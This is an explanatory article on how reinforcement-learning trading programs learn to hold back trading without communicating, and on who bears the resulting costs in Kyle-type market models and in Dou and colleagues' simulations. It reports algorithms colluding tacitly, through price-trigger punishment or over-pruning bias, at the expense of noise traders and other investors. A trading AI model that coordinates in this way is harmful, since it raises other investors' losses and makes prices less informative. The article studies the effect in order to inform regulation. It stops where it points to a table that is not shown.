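# Who Bears the Cost When Autonomous Trading Agents Coordinate Without Communicating

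## How trading divides gains and losses, and what coordination without communication means

Autonomous trading agents are programs that decide for themselves how much of an asset to buy or sell, and that adjust their behaviour based on the profits they earn. Older trading programs follow rules that people wrote in advance. Newer ones use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, records the results, and comes to favour the actions that worked best. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has already approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning.

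Several such programs learning in the same market may end up competing less hard than rival traders normally would, even though nobody tells them to and they exchange no messages. If they earn more as a result, the extra money comes from other people in the market. Which people lose that money is a question of incidence, the economist's word for how a cost is divided among participants once prices have adjusted. For example, landlords may pay a tax to the state but pass its cost on to their tenants through higher rent.

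### The participants

Retail investors are individuals who trade with their own savings. Index funds hold the securities in a published index, in the same proportions, and trade mainly when savers put money in or take it out, or when the index changes. Other institutions, such as pension funds, insurers and actively managed mutual funds, trade to invest contributions, to offset a risk they already carry, or to act on a manager's opinion.

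Informed speculators know something about an asset's value that the price does not yet reflect. Dou and colleagues have in mind quantitative hedge funds and firms that trade with their own capital. Such a firm typically has one team that finds the signal and another that turns it into orders. The learning agents that Dou and colleagues study do the second job, taking the signal as given and deciding how aggressively to trade on it.

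Market makers stand ready to buy and sell at prices they post. Anyone who trades at those prices is a liquidity taker.

Economic models instead classify traders by motive. In these models, a noise trader is anyone whose orders are unrelated to the asset's value. A retail investor who sells shares to replace a boiler is a noise trader that day, and so is an index fund that buys because new savings have arrived, however well its managers understand the companies. Dou and colleagues add the information-insensitive investor, who ignores current news, buying when the price is below a long-run average and selling when it is above. They include in this group both retail investors who read price charts and pension funds that buy more protection when it is cheap. A theorem that noise traders lose therefore does not by itself show that retail investors lose.

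Firms also change roles. According to Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, fast trading firms had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s. Harris (2015), in *Trading and Electronic Markets*, names dealing and arbitrage as their most common strategies. The same firm can thus post prices at one moment and trade against someone else's outdated prices the next. Most exchanges also let any patient investor post a price and wait, so a pension fund sometimes earns the spread that it pays on other days.

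### A small trade in dollars

Suppose a share will be worth either $101 or $99 by the end of the day, with even odds. One trader in five already knows which. The others buy or sell for other reasons, in equal numbers. A market maker who traded with everyone at $100 would lose $1 to each informed trader and, on average, make nothing from the rest. This loss from trading with someone better informed is called adverse selection.

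To break even, the market maker sells at $100.20 and buys at $99.80, and the 40-cent gap is called the spread. Three in five purchases come when the share is worth $101 and the rest when it is worth $99, so the shares it sells are worth $100.20 on average. Over ten trades, it loses 80 cents to each of two informed traders and gains an average of 20 cents from each of the eight others, so its losses and gains both total $1.60.

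Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that a spread of this kind arises even if the market maker has no costs and competition holds its profit to zero. The spread generally widens as the number of informed traders grows or their information improves. If ordinary traders can decline to trade at a bad price, the spread may widen until no pair of prices lets the market maker break even, and trading stops.

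Large orders carry a further cost because they move the price. Price impact, written λ (lambda), is the change in price per unit traded. If every 100 shares bought raise the price by 10 cents, λ is $0.001 per share, and an order for 300 shares raises the price by 30 cents. The main reason is again adverse selection, because a market maker who sees heavy buying suspects that some buyer has information the market maker lacks.

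### Why the profits sum to zero

If an asset trades at price p and turns out to be worth v, the buyer gains v − p and the seller gains p − v. These amounts cancel in every trade, so all participants' trading profits, measured against the asset's final value, sum to zero as a matter of accounting.

Theory mostly uses a special case in which the market maker breaks even. *Information thermodynamics of financial markets* (2020) sets out this case, where the informed traders' expected gain equals the noise traders' expected loss. Noise traders pay the spread, and *Optimal Transport and Risk Aversion in Kyle's Model of Informed Trading* (2020) shows that on average those payments offset what the market maker loses to the informed trader. If the market maker earns more than it needs to break even, the extra also comes from the noise traders.

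The identity applies to trading, not ownership. A fund that holds a share for twenty years while the company grows takes nothing from anyone. Harris therefore calls investing zero-sum only when performance is measured against the whole market, and negative-sum after transaction costs. He argues that uninformed traders lose on average simply because they trade, since dealers widen their bid-ask spreads to recover from all traders what they lose to informed ones. People who do not trade avoid this loss, which he thinks explains much of the popularity of index funds.

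### What the identity leaves out

The sum includes only trades that happen. An investor in the example above might be 10 cents a share better off selling at $100. If the market maker offers $99.80, she keeps her shares and loses that 10-cent gain, which nobody else receives.

Models with noise traders leave out the loss from abandoned trades, because their noise traders deal at any price. *Welfare Cost of Informed Trade* (Glosten, 2009) lets ordinary traders refuse. If an asset is equally likely to be worth $0 or $1, and 20% of arriving traders are perfectly informed, the paper's formulas give a spread of 25 cents and a loss from abandoned trades of 1.25 cents per arrival. With 40% informed, the spread is 67 cents and the loss is 6.7 cents, so the loss grows more than fivefold while the spread grows less than threefold. Over the whole life of a piece of information, more informed trading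 can instead reduce the total loss, because the price reflects the news sooner and spreads then shrink.

A trial that the Securities and Exchange Commission began in October 2016 gives some evidence on the size of such effects. One group of shares had to be quoted in steps of five cents, and their spreads widened. Aliyev, Gaudiosi and Putnins (2025), in *Estimating Gains from Trade in Financial Markets*, estimate that this cost traders $53–106 million a year, while market makers' revenue rose by up to $66 million on the New York Stock Exchange and up to $78 million on Nasdaq. The traders' figure includes both the extra spread on trades that went ahead and the value of trades that did not, so it overstates the pure waste. The market makers' figures measure revenue rather than profit.

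The identity also leaves out how people use prices. Managers, lenders, directors and regulators learn from prices and act on what they learn, as Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012) describe. *Price Informativeness and Investment Sensitivity to Stock Price* reports evidence that managers use the private information in their own company's share price when they decide on investment. If speculators trade less on what they know, prices reflect less of it, and some of those decisions will be worse, which can harm people who own no shares.

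### Holding back without an agreement

Now suppose two speculators, A and B, both know that a share priced at $100 will be worth $101. Every 100 shares either of them buys raises the price by 10 cents, and both pay the price that results from their combined order.

| | Shares bought by A and B | A's profit | B's profit | Loss to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 333 and 333 | $111 | $111 | $222 |
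| Both hold back | 250 and 250 | $125 | $125 | $250 |
| Only B holds back | 333 and 250 | $139 | $104 | $243 |

The competitive benchmark is the one-shot Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its current profit by changing only its own order. Here, that is 333 shares each. The cartel benchmark is the outcome that maximises the agents' joint profit, here 250 shares each. Tacit coordination is any behaviour that raises joint profit above the competitive level without agreement or messages.

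The last column shows that the other side loses $250 in total when both speculators hold back. It would have lost $222 even if A and B had competed, because they know something it does not. Coordination therefore adds $28, or a ninth of the total. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, give the same proportion for two traders in the Kyle model, the standard model of trading on private information, where the cartel earns nine-eighths of the competitive profit. The proportion rises with the number of rivals. Five competing speculators would earn only $139 between them in this example, so a cartel of five would add $111. Published figures for what investors lose to sophisticated traders are nearly always total losses, and ending coordination would recover only part of them. Who on the other side bears the added $28 depends on how the market maker changes its prices in response.

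Researchers express such outcomes as a collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at the cartel benchmark. Dou and colleagues compute it from profits, while Tran and Yu compute it mainly from how aggressively the agents trade, and the two measures can differ considerably. In the table's last row, the joint profit of $243 gives an index of 0.75, but the 583 shares bought give only 0.5. Agent A in that row trades exactly as it would under competition, so a profit index of 0.75 does not mean that both agents are holding back.

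The same row shows why coordination might be fragile. If B holds back, A gains $14 by returning to 333 shares and B loses $21. In enforced collusion, the prospect of punishment deters A from doing this. B would respond by trading aggressively for a while, which would move the price against A and make the deviation unprofitable overall. But A may also hold back without any threat of punishment, perhaps because it has misjudged what aggressive trading would earn.

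Prices and profits alone cannot distinguish these cases, so Tran and Yu copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to deviate for a single period, and compare its rival's behavior in the copy and the original. If the rival does not respond, no agent is enforcing anything, whatever the value of the index. Dou and colleagues call both cases collusion, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) applies the word to any prices above the competitive level, while warning that the two ideas are not the same. The distinction makes no difference to the person who loses the $28, but it matters for the remedy, because a remedy that works by removing a threat has no effect where there was no threat.

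### How a Q-learning agent learns

Most of the simulation evidence comes from Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. Dou and colleagues say it is widely adopted in practice, but *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that it is widely used to set product prices. Q-learning appeals to researchers because they can see every step.

The program keeps a table with one cell for each pairing of a situation and an action. The number in the cell estimates the profit, present and future, from taking that action in that situation. After each period the program revises the one cell it has just used:

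new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate, the weight on new experience, and ρ is the discount factor, today's value of a dollar received next period. Suppose α is 0.1 and ρ is 0.95, and in some situation the program estimates that buying 333 shares is worth $2,300 and buying 250 is worth $2,295, so it buys 333. Noise traders happen to buy heavily at the same moment, the price overshoots, and the program loses $60. Its highest estimate for any action in the next situation is $2,400. The new experience is therefore worth −60 + 0.95 × 2,400 = $2,220, and the revised estimate for buying 333 shares is 0.9 × 2,300 + 0.1 × 2,220 = $2,292.

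The estimate for 333 shares is now $2,292, below the $2,295 estimate for the cautious order, so the program will rank the cautious order higher the next time this situation arises. The estimate for 333 shares won't change, even if it is wrong, until the program tries that order in that situation again.

The program therefore needs to explore, which means that with a small probability it ignores its table and picks an action at random. The rest of the time it exploits, taking the action with the highest estimate. Exploring corrects mistaken estimates, but it costs money and makes the market harder for the other programs to learn, because they are adapting to a rival that acts partly at random. Designers usually start with a lot of exploration and gradually reduce it towards zero, at which point any remaining errors may become permanent.

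*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) drew economists' attention to coordination without communication, though it studied sellers of products rather than traders. In its simulated market, two Q-learning sellers chose among 15 possible prices and remembered one period. Their profits ended up 70–90% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, though learning typically took hundreds of thousands of periods. When one seller cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually raised their prices again, a pattern the researchers interpreted as punishment.

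Later work has confirmed the high prices but disputed whether punishment sustains them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers and found that a forced price rise set off the same reaction as a cut, which would be unusual if the reaction were a punishment. The one-period price cut that Calvano and colleagues had tested lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best possible deviation raised the deviator's profit by 17.5% on average. Tran and Yu still classify such sellers as punishers, because in their runs the rival answered a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large and the deviation lost money. The findings are compatible because these sellers deter a simple one-period cut but not a well-planned deviation. Prices stay high because neither seller finds the better plan.

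## What theory predicts about who pays

In the earlier example, two speculators who held back added $28 to everyone else's loss. To work out who bears that $28, economists usually start from the model in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985), which has a single informed trader. Dou and colleagues extend the model to several informed traders, as do Tran and Yu.

### The noise traders' loss in the Kyle market

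An asset's value v has a normal distribution with mean v̄ and standard deviation σ_v. Each of I speculators knows v and chooses an order. Noise traders together place an order u, which is independent of v and has mean zero and standard deviation σ_u. The market maker sees only y, the sum of all these orders, so it cannot tell informed orders from noise. Kyle describes noise trading as camouflage for the informed trader. Competition among market makers forces the price to equal the asset's expected value given y.

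Suppose the price follows p = v̄ + λy, and each speculator orders β shares for every dollar by which v exceeds v̄. A speculator who maximises its own profit, taking the others' orders as given, chooses

β = 1 / [λ(I + 1)]

The market maker breaks even only if λ is the slope of the best forecast of v from y:

λ = Iβσ_v² / (I²β²σ_v² + σ_u²)

Together, the two equations give λ = (σ_v/σ_u) × √I/(I + 1) and β = σ_u/(σ_v√I).

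Noise traders pay p for something worth v, so they lose (p − v)u. Neither v nor the speculators' orders have any connection with u, so those terms average out. What remains is the price movement that noise traders cause themselves:

expected loss = λσ_u² = σ_vσ_u√I/(I + 1)

In units of σ_vσ_u, noise traders lose 0.471 to two competing speculators, 0.373 to five and 0.287 to ten. A cartel splits the order that a single informed trader would place, so noise traders lose 0.5 to it, the same as when I = 1. Full coordination therefore adds about 6% to their loss with two speculators, 34% with five and 74% with ten. Partial coordination adds proportionally less, so two speculators with a profit index of 0.75 add about 4.5%.

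The price becomes more sensitive to orders when speculators trade less, up to a point. Ten competitors order about three times as much as a cartel would on the same news. If they hold back, an order of a given size implies a bigger gap between price and value, so the market maker moves the price further in response. If they held back even more than a cartel would, noise would dominate the order flow and λ would fall again. Noise traders cannot lose more than 0.5 as long as the market maker breaks even and orders are proportional to the news.

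Ten speculators are unlikely to add the full 74%, because in Dou and colleagues' theory the collusion index generally falls as the number of speculators rises.

### Before and after the market maker reprices

These figures assume that the market maker knows how the speculators behave. The table gives each group's gain or loss, in units of σ_vσ_u, when the speculators instead form a cartel and the market maker keeps using the λ that suited competition.

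| Speculators | Noise traders' loss under competition | Cartel's gain at the old λ | Market maker's loss at the old λ | Noise traders' loss after repricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.471 | 0.530 | 0.059 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.373 | 0.671 | 0.298 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.870 | 0.582 | 0.500 |

A cartel facing a fixed λ earns σ_v²/(4λ), which is 0.530 in the first row. Noise traders still lose 0.471 because the speculators affect their average loss only through λ, which has not changed. The market maker loses the remaining 0.059.

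The earlier example matches the first row if σ_v is $1 and σ_u is 471 shares. The competitive λ is then $0.001 per share, and the speculators earn $222 on average. As a cartel they earn $250, and the extra $28 comes from the market maker. Once the market maker reprices, λ rises to about $0.00106, and the noise traders' loss and the cartel's profit are both $236. The added loss is then about $13.50 instead of $28, and noise traders bear all of it.

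How long the market maker keeps losing money depends on how quickly it notices. If it re-estimated λ once, from a long run of the two-member cartel's trades, λ would rise from 0.471 to 0.499 (in units of σ_v/σ_u), very close to 0.5. But that change is small and the relationship is noisy, so the market maker would need more than a thousand rounds of trading to detect it by the usual standard of two standard errors. With ten speculators it would notice much sooner, because it would be losing twice as much as it collected from noise traders.

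When an experiment holds λ fixed, any extra profit therefore comes from the market maker by construction, so the experiment cannot show harm to noise traders. Tran and Yu keep λ at its competitive value for their language-model traders to have exact benchmarks. They re-estimate λ in their Q-learning runs, as Dou and colleagues do in theirs.

The after-repricing column is a little too simple because noise traders in Kyle's model never change their orders. If they could cut their orders by 5.7% when two speculators formed a cartel, their trading loss would fall back to its competitive level, but they would forgo those trades. People who use prices only for information also lose, because a cartel moves the expected price only half of the way from v̄ to v, while two competitors move it two-thirds of the way.

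### Investors who trade against the price

In Kyle's market, only the market maker responds to the price. Dou and colleagues add information-insensitive investors, whose combined order is −ξ(p − v̄). They buy ξ units for each dollar the price p is below v̄ and sell ξ units for each dollar it is above. The market maker in this model also dislikes holding inventory, so it chooses the price to minimise the square of its inventory plus θ times the square of its pricing error, where θ is a small constant.

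If ξ is close to zero, the market maker sets Kyle's price. If ξ is large, the market maker sets the price at which information-insensitive investors will absorb everyone else's orders. These investors' demand then fixes λ at roughly 1/ξ, so coordination among speculators does not make the price more sensitive to orders.

In this market, noise traders lose σ_u²/ξ whether or not the speculators compete. The market maker holds almost no inventory and roughly breaks even, so the information-insensitive investors bear the whole added loss from collusion. That loss equals the cartel's gain, which is 12.5% of the speculators' combined competitive profit with two speculators and 80% with five. The gain is only 6% and 34% in Kyle's market, where repricing offsets part of it.

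Information-insensitive investors can still make money overall when speculators coordinate. They also take the other side of noise traders' orders, and if noise trading is heavy enough, they earn more from noise traders than they lose to speculators, as happened in one of Dou and colleagues' simulations. Even then, coordination costs them money, because they would have earned more if the speculators had competed.

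### When market makers coordinate

Coordination among market makers affects customers through the bid-ask spread. In the model of Glosten and Milgrom, a competitive market maker sells at the asset's expected value given that the next customer wants to buy, and buys at its expected value given that the customer wants to sell. Glosten and Harris (1988), in *Components of the bid/ask spread*, call the gap between these prices the adverse-selection component. If market makers also keep an amount c on every trade, they sell for c more and buy for c less. Any part of c above their costs is a markup.

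Take again the share that will be worth $101 or $99. Of every ten traders who arrive, two know which it will be. The other eight trade for reasons of their own. Six of them would give up to 50 cents a share to trade, and the other two would give up only 25 cents. Competing market makers sell at $100.20 and buy at $99.80, and all ten trade.

Market makers acting as a cartel do best by selling at $100.50 and buying at $99.50, the widest quotes the six will accept. The other two ordinary traders leave. Two of the eight remaining traders are informed, so a market maker would now need 25 cents on each side of $100 to break even, up from 20 cents. The rest of the 50 cents charged on each side is markup. Of the extra 30 cents each customer pays, 25 cents is markup and 5 cents is adverse selection, which rises because only ordinary traders leave.

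| Gain per ten arriving traders | Competing market makers | Coordinating market makers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two informed speculators | $1.60 | $1.00 | −$0.60 |
| Six ordinary traders who stay | $1.80 | $0.00 | −$1.80 |
| Two ordinary traders who leave | $0.10 | $0.00 | −$0.10 |
| Market makers | $0.00 | $2.00 | +$2.00 |
| Total | $3.50 | $3.00 | −$0.50 |

The ordinary traders' rows show what trading is worth to them minus what they pay for it. Customers lose $2.50 in total, and market makers gain $2.00. The remaining 50 cents of the loss is the value of the two trades that no longer happen.

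Every liquidity taker who still trades, including informed speculators, pays the same extra 30 cents. Informed speculators therefore lose money when market makers coordinate and make more when speculators coordinate, while ordinary traders lose in both cases.

Patient investors limit the markup. Glosten and Milgrom point out that anyone who posts a price competes with the market maker. A pension fund willing to sell at $100.40, for example, could take the trade and earn part of the markup. The cartel can sustain its quotes only if too few investors do this or they do it too slowly.

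Glosten and Milgrom also show how an outsider might separate the parts of a spread. Adverse selection moves the price permanently because each purchase reveals some news. The amount c has only a temporary effect, making the price bounce when a sale at the low price follows a purchase at the high one. If the adverse-selection part of the spread is Ψ, and purchases and sales are equally likely, successive price changes have a covariance of −(cΨ/2 + c²), which is zero when c is zero. But this method measures c as a whole. A market maker with high costs produces the same bounce as one with a cartel's markup, so the bounce alone is poor evidence of coordination.

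Glosten and Milgrom suggest that everyone could be better off if market makers had some monopoly power, with a rule limiting the spread. If informed trading shuts a competitive market down, it stays shut until the news comes out some other way. A market maker with monopoly power could lose money on some trades, learn from them, and recover the loss on others. Programs that learned to quote wide spreads on their own would face no limit on the spread unless an exchange imposed one.

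### Enforcing restraint through prices alone

A speculator that holds back gives up an immediate profit, so enforced collusion needs a way to detect speculators that stop holding back. Speculators can see the price but not each other's orders. Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed a similar problem in 1984, for firms that see the market price but not each other's output. A low price could mean that a rival has secretly produced more or that demand was weak. In their model, firms restrict output until the price falls below a trigger, then compete for a set number of periods before restricting it again. No firm cheats in equilibrium, but weak demand still sets off price wars, because firms that ignored low prices could not deter cheating.

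Dou and colleagues apply this price-trigger strategy to trading. Once v is known, speculators can calculate the price they should have seen if everyone had held back. If the actual price moved too far beyond it, in the direction that extra informed trading would push it, they may return to competitive orders for several periods.

The dollar example shows why this is hard. If A and B both hold back on a share worth $101, the expected price is $100.50. If A returns to 333 shares, the expected price rises by 8.3 cents. Noise orders move the price with a standard deviation of 47 cents. If the trigger is one standard deviation above the original expected price, at $100.97, noise alone sets it off in about 16% of periods, and A's larger order raises that to between 20% and 21%.

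Under the harshest possible punishment, one alarm ends coordination for good. Holding back earns A an extra $14 a period, and a false alarm would end the arrangement after about six periods on average, so A has about $88 to lose. Deviating earns A $14 immediately and raises the chance of losing the $88 by less than five percentage points, an expected cost of about $4, so A will deviate.

Moving the trigger further out hardly helps. A deviation is worth avoiding only if it at least doubles the chance of an alarm, and in this market that happens only when false alarms occur in fewer than one period in 10,000. Such a remote threat deters only speculators who barely discount the future. Repricing makes matters worse because it cuts A's reward for holding back from $14 a period to less than $7.

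Less noise trading would not solve the problem in Kyle's market. With a tenth as much noise, λ is ten times as large and speculators order a tenth as much, so A's deviation still moves the price by 8.3 cents and noise still moves it by 47 cents.

Dou and colleagues prove a general version of this result. No price-trigger strategy can sustain collusion if information-insensitive investors are too few relative to θ, the weight on accurate pricing, however little noise trading there is. They argue this is because informed speculators in such a market must already trade cautiously to protect the value of their information, so prices reveal too little about anyone's orders.

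With many information-insensitive investors, λ stays near 1/ξ and the speculators' orders no longer shrink along with the noise. If ξ = 500 and σ_v = 1, as in Dou and colleagues' simulations, and v is 1 above its mean, a speculator that switches from the cartel order to the competitive one moves the price by about 0.083. This deviation is obvious when σ_u is 0.1, because noise then moves the price by only 0.0002, but it is hidden when σ_u is 100 and noise moves the price by 0.2. Heavy noise trading therefore rules out price-trigger strategies even where there are many information-insensitive investors, which is the other half of the proposition. In an earlier draft, Dou and colleagues combined the two halves, arguing that speculators need both prices informative enough to expose a deviation and a price impact low enough to leave them a profit.

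Speculators can enforce collusion when ξ is large and σ_u is small. The noise traders' loss, σ_u²/ξ, is then negligible, so information-insensitive investors bear almost all of the cost.

Market makers can monitor one another more easily when an exchange displays their quotes, because rivals see an undercut directly, without noise. They are also more tempted to undercut, since the best price attracts the next customer.

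Speculators can coordinate even where they cannot enforce coordination. Dou and colleagues prove that if all speculators undervalue aggressive trading and never test that belief, any degree of restraint up to the cartel's can persist, at every level of noise and with any number of information-insensitive investors. The proof assumes the mistaken belief, so it does not show how often learning programs would form it.

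### Which investors fill which role

A noise trader loses more when others trade in the same direction at the same time. In Kyle's market, its expected loss is λ times the covariance between its own order and the total noise order. At a λ of $0.001, a fund that buys or sells 100 shares independently of the others loses $10 on average. If three other funds always make the same trade, each of the four loses $40 on average, because each pays for the price movement that all of them cause. An investor that tends to trade against the total noise order makes money.

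Index funds that follow the same index often have to buy the same shares on the same day, so in the model they lose more per share than a retail investor who sells to replace a boiler. Retail investors who all act on the same rumour also lose more per share. Coordination among speculators raises λ, which raises all of these losses by the same percentage.

Who bears the added loss also depends on whether an investor responds to the price. A pension fund that buys a fixed quantity every month bears it in a market like Kyle's, while one that buys more when the price drops bears it where ξ is large. Many funds do some of both, and theory cannot determine the proportion.

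The choice of market also matters, because a finding about who loses in one market may not carry over to another. Dou and colleagues build their main illustration around options and futures that are about to expire, where a new contract replaces the old one each period. Hedgers and short-term speculators trade these heavily, whereas an ordinary share index fund mostly trades the shares themselves.

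Patient investors can also take on the market maker's role by posting prices. A retail investor who posts an order and forgets about it supplies liquidity at an outdated price, and could share the loss that market makers in the model bear when they are slow to reprice.

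## Simulations of speculators that learn to hold back

Theory can show who would pay if speculators held back, but not whether trading programs would learn to do so. Dou and colleagues tested this by replacing the speculators in their model with Q-learning programs. They let the programs trade until their behaviour settled, then recorded what each group in the market gained or lost. The latest version of their paper is from July 2025, and they list it as under revision for the *American Economic Review*.

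### The simulated market

Two programs trade a new asset in every period. Its value v takes one of ten equally likely levels, spaced to approximate a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Before trading, each program receives v and the previous period's value and price. It never receives the other program's orders or the rule the market uses to set prices.

Each program chooses from 15 order sizes, from slightly below the cartel order to slightly above the competitive one. In the earlier dollar example, the range would be 242 to 342 shares. A program therefore cannot learn to stay out of the market or to trade far more than the competitive order. The 31 price levels, ten past values and ten current values make 3,100 possible situations, so each program's table has 46,500 cells.

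A period runs as follows:

1. Each program submits an order, and noise traders submit a random one with standard deviation σ_u.
2. The market maker sees only the total and sets the price p.
3. Information-insensitive investors see the price and trade −ξ(p − v̄).
4. The asset pays v, and each program uses its profit to revise one cell of its table.

The market maker starts with no information about how the others behave. It fits two straight lines to data from past periods, 10,000 of them in the main runs. One relates the asset's value to the total order, and the other relates the demand of information-insensitive investors to the price. It uses both estimates in its pricing rule. The market maker has ample time to adjust to the programs, so the losses reported below already reflect its repricing. Dou and colleagues report that their results also hold when the market maker is itself a Q-learning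 program.

At first the programs choose entirely at random. The randomness fades so slowly that random choices alone lead a program to try each order size about 1.3 million times, or an average of only about 430 times in each of 3,100 situations. A session ends once neither program has changed its preferred order in any situation for a million periods in a row, which takes between 20 million and 50 billion periods. Each experiment consists of 1,000 independent sessions.

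### Price triggers in quiet markets

With many information-insensitive investors (ξ = 500) and little noise (σ_u = 0.1), the collusion index averages about 0.75, and the programs earn about 10% more than they would under competition. Because joint profit changes little near its maximum, orders only halfway between the competitive and cartel sizes are enough to reach this index. In the dollar example, each program would buy about 292 shares instead of 333.

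Dou and colleagues trace how the programs learn to hold back. Early on, each program faces a rival that chooses at random and so trades less, on average, than a competitive trader would. Aggressive orders do well against such a rival, so both programs come to rate them highly. As the programs explore less, both therefore trade aggressively, the price moves further towards v, and profits fall. Over many periods, their estimates for aggressive orders fall too.

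Eventually, the estimates for aggressive orders after a moderate price move drop below those for cautious ones. Both programs then trade cautiously, which keeps price moves moderate, so the next period starts from the same kind of situation. The good profits that follow raise the estimates for cautious orders further. But after a large price move, aggressive orders still have the highest estimates, and both programs return to them for a while. This amounts to a price-trigger strategy, even though neither program has a model of its rival.

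Several tests support this account. In one, the researchers waited until the programs had settled and then added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against them. When the extra order was 0.25% of a program's average order, the programs did not respond. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next period, by roughly the same amount for all three sizes, and slightly more aggressively than usual in the period after that. A trigger would produce this on–off pattern, whereas a program that reacted in proportion to the price would have responded more to the larger shocks.

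Dou and colleagues also plot these responses beside those of a theoretical price-trigger strategy, and the two look alike. But they chose the length, threshold and probability of the theoretical punishment to match the simulation, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than the on–off pattern.

In another test, they forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period. It earned more than usual, and its rival earned less. In the next period both traded aggressively, and both earned less than usual. The rival's response is hard to explain as ordinary profit-seeking, because the most profitable immediate response to a more aggressive trader is a smaller order. The program that deviated also traded aggressively during this punishment because it reacted to the same past price as its rival.

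Both tests push the price in the same direction as extra informed trading would. Tran and Yu cite Epivent and Lambin (2024), in which Q-learning sellers also start price wars after a rival *raises* its price. Testing a shock that made the price move less than usual would help show whether the trading programs punish aggression in particular or react to any unfamiliar price.

The most informative test removed the past price from the programs' inputs. With the market and the choice of orders unchanged, the index fell to zero. Coordination in quiet markets therefore depends on the programs having access to the past price. Adding more past information to the inputs, such as order flow or a longer price history, raised the programs' profits.

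The index also depends on how heavily the programs weight future profits. It rose when Dou and colleagues raised the discount factor ρ from 0.05 to 0.95, as expected if the prospect of losing future profits sustains the arrangement. Their numerical checks found no profitable small deviations. Larger and better-planned deviations are a harder test, which the product sellers that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained failed.

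### Over-pruning in noisy markets

When σ_u is 100, noise usually moves the price more than a rival would by switching from the cartel order to the competitive one, so a program can learn little from the past price about whether its rival held back. Price triggers disappear, as theory predicts. The programs still hold back, because of what Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias.

Suppose v is 1 above its mean and the rival places the cartel order of 125 units. An aggressive order of 167 units would earn about 69 on average, about 7 more than the 62.5 from a cautious order of 125 units. But noise gives the aggressive order's profit a standard deviation of 33, compared with 25 for the cautious order. In the quiet market, noise would change the aggressive order's profit by only about 0.03.

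If noise traders happen to buy at the same time as the program, the price overshoots and the program may lose heavily. It then lowers its estimate for the order it used and stops choosing that order, so it rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. If noise traders happen to sell, the program makes an unusually large profit and raises its estimate too far, but it keeps choosing the order, and ordinary results bring the estimate back down. Estimates that are too low therefore tend to last longer than those that are too high. Aggressive orders are more exposed to noise, so the program drops them more often.

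More training does not solve the problem, because the learning rate α stays at 0.01. With a constant rate, older tries count for less and less, so an estimate is never more precise than an average of about 200 tries. In the example, the estimate for the aggressive order has an error with a standard deviation of about 2.4, while neighbouring orders on the menu differ in value by less than 1. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that α would have to decline to zero for the estimates to converge reliably, but say that practitioners often hold such settings constant.

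The forced-deviation test gives a different result here. The program that deviates still gains at its rival's expense, but the rival does not react, and the deviator returns to its cautious order in the next period. Changing ρ has almost no effect on the index. Both results are consistent with a market where neither program punishes the other for deviating. Dou and colleagues call this coordination through "artificial stupidity", and they use "artificial intelligence" for coordination through price triggers.

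As noise increases from a very low level, the index first falls because prices become less useful for monitoring, then rises because over-pruning becomes more severe. When ξ is 500, price triggers dominate up to a σ_u of about 3, and over-pruning dominates from about 20 upward.

A high index in a noisy market is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of the menu lies between the cartel order and the competitive order. Two programs that chose from it at random would average an index of about 0.68 and earn about 53 each, compared with about 49 for fully competitive programs and about 55 for cartel members. The simulated programs earn about 54 when σ_u is 100 and 54.5 when it is 250, so they are only somewhat more cautious than random choice would make them. The quiet-market runs do not have this weakness, because programs there learned to compete from the same menu once the past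 price was removed.

At a workshop at IESE, a business school, Hao Yang discussed the work of Dou and colleagues and described the bias as a form of risk aversion. He pointed to similar behaviour in his own simulations of currency crises, in which Q-learning speculators attack a currency less often than they might, and some crises are avoided as a result. Such programs may therefore tend towards safe actions in general, and whether this hurts other people depends on the market.

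The two mechanisms may also need different remedies. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting a program's memory or complexity could prevent price triggers but make over-pruning worse. In their experiment with the past price, such a limit restored competition when noise was low, so the approach is risky mainly in noisy markets.

### Who gains and who loses

The paper reports each group's average gain or loss per period in four markets. The amounts are in the model's own units.

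| ξ | σ_u | Each speculator | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders | Market makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | +54 | −108 | About 0 | About 0 |
| 500 | 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 | About 0 |
| 500 | 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 | About 0 |
| 5 | 2 | +0.54 | Negligible | −1.08 | About 0 |

These are total losses, including what investors would lose even if the speculators competed. In the first market, the speculators' profits are about 10% above the competitive level, so they would have earned about 98 between them if they had competed. Coordination therefore accounts for roughly 10 of the 108 that information-insensitive investors lose.

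A single period shows how the added loss arises. Suppose v is 1 above its mean. If the speculators compete, the price rises by 0.67, and information-insensitive investors sell 333 units, each for 0.33 less than it is worth, losing 111. If the speculators hold back halfway, the price rises by only 0.58. The investors then sell only 292 units, but each for 0.42 less than it is worth, so they lose more, about 122.

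The split between groups changes greatly as noise increases, and Dou and colleagues interpret this as a change in who pays for coordination. In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, an interview with two of the researchers, Goldstein says noise traders become the main source of collusive profits when the market is very noisy. He suggests regulators could use such findings to decide which investors to protect.

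The added losses lead to a different conclusion. When ξ is 500, noise traders lose σ_u²/ξ whether or not the speculators compete, which is 20 when σ_u is 100 and 125 when σ_u is 250. The paper reports the same losses. The competitive losses in the next table follow from the model's formulas.

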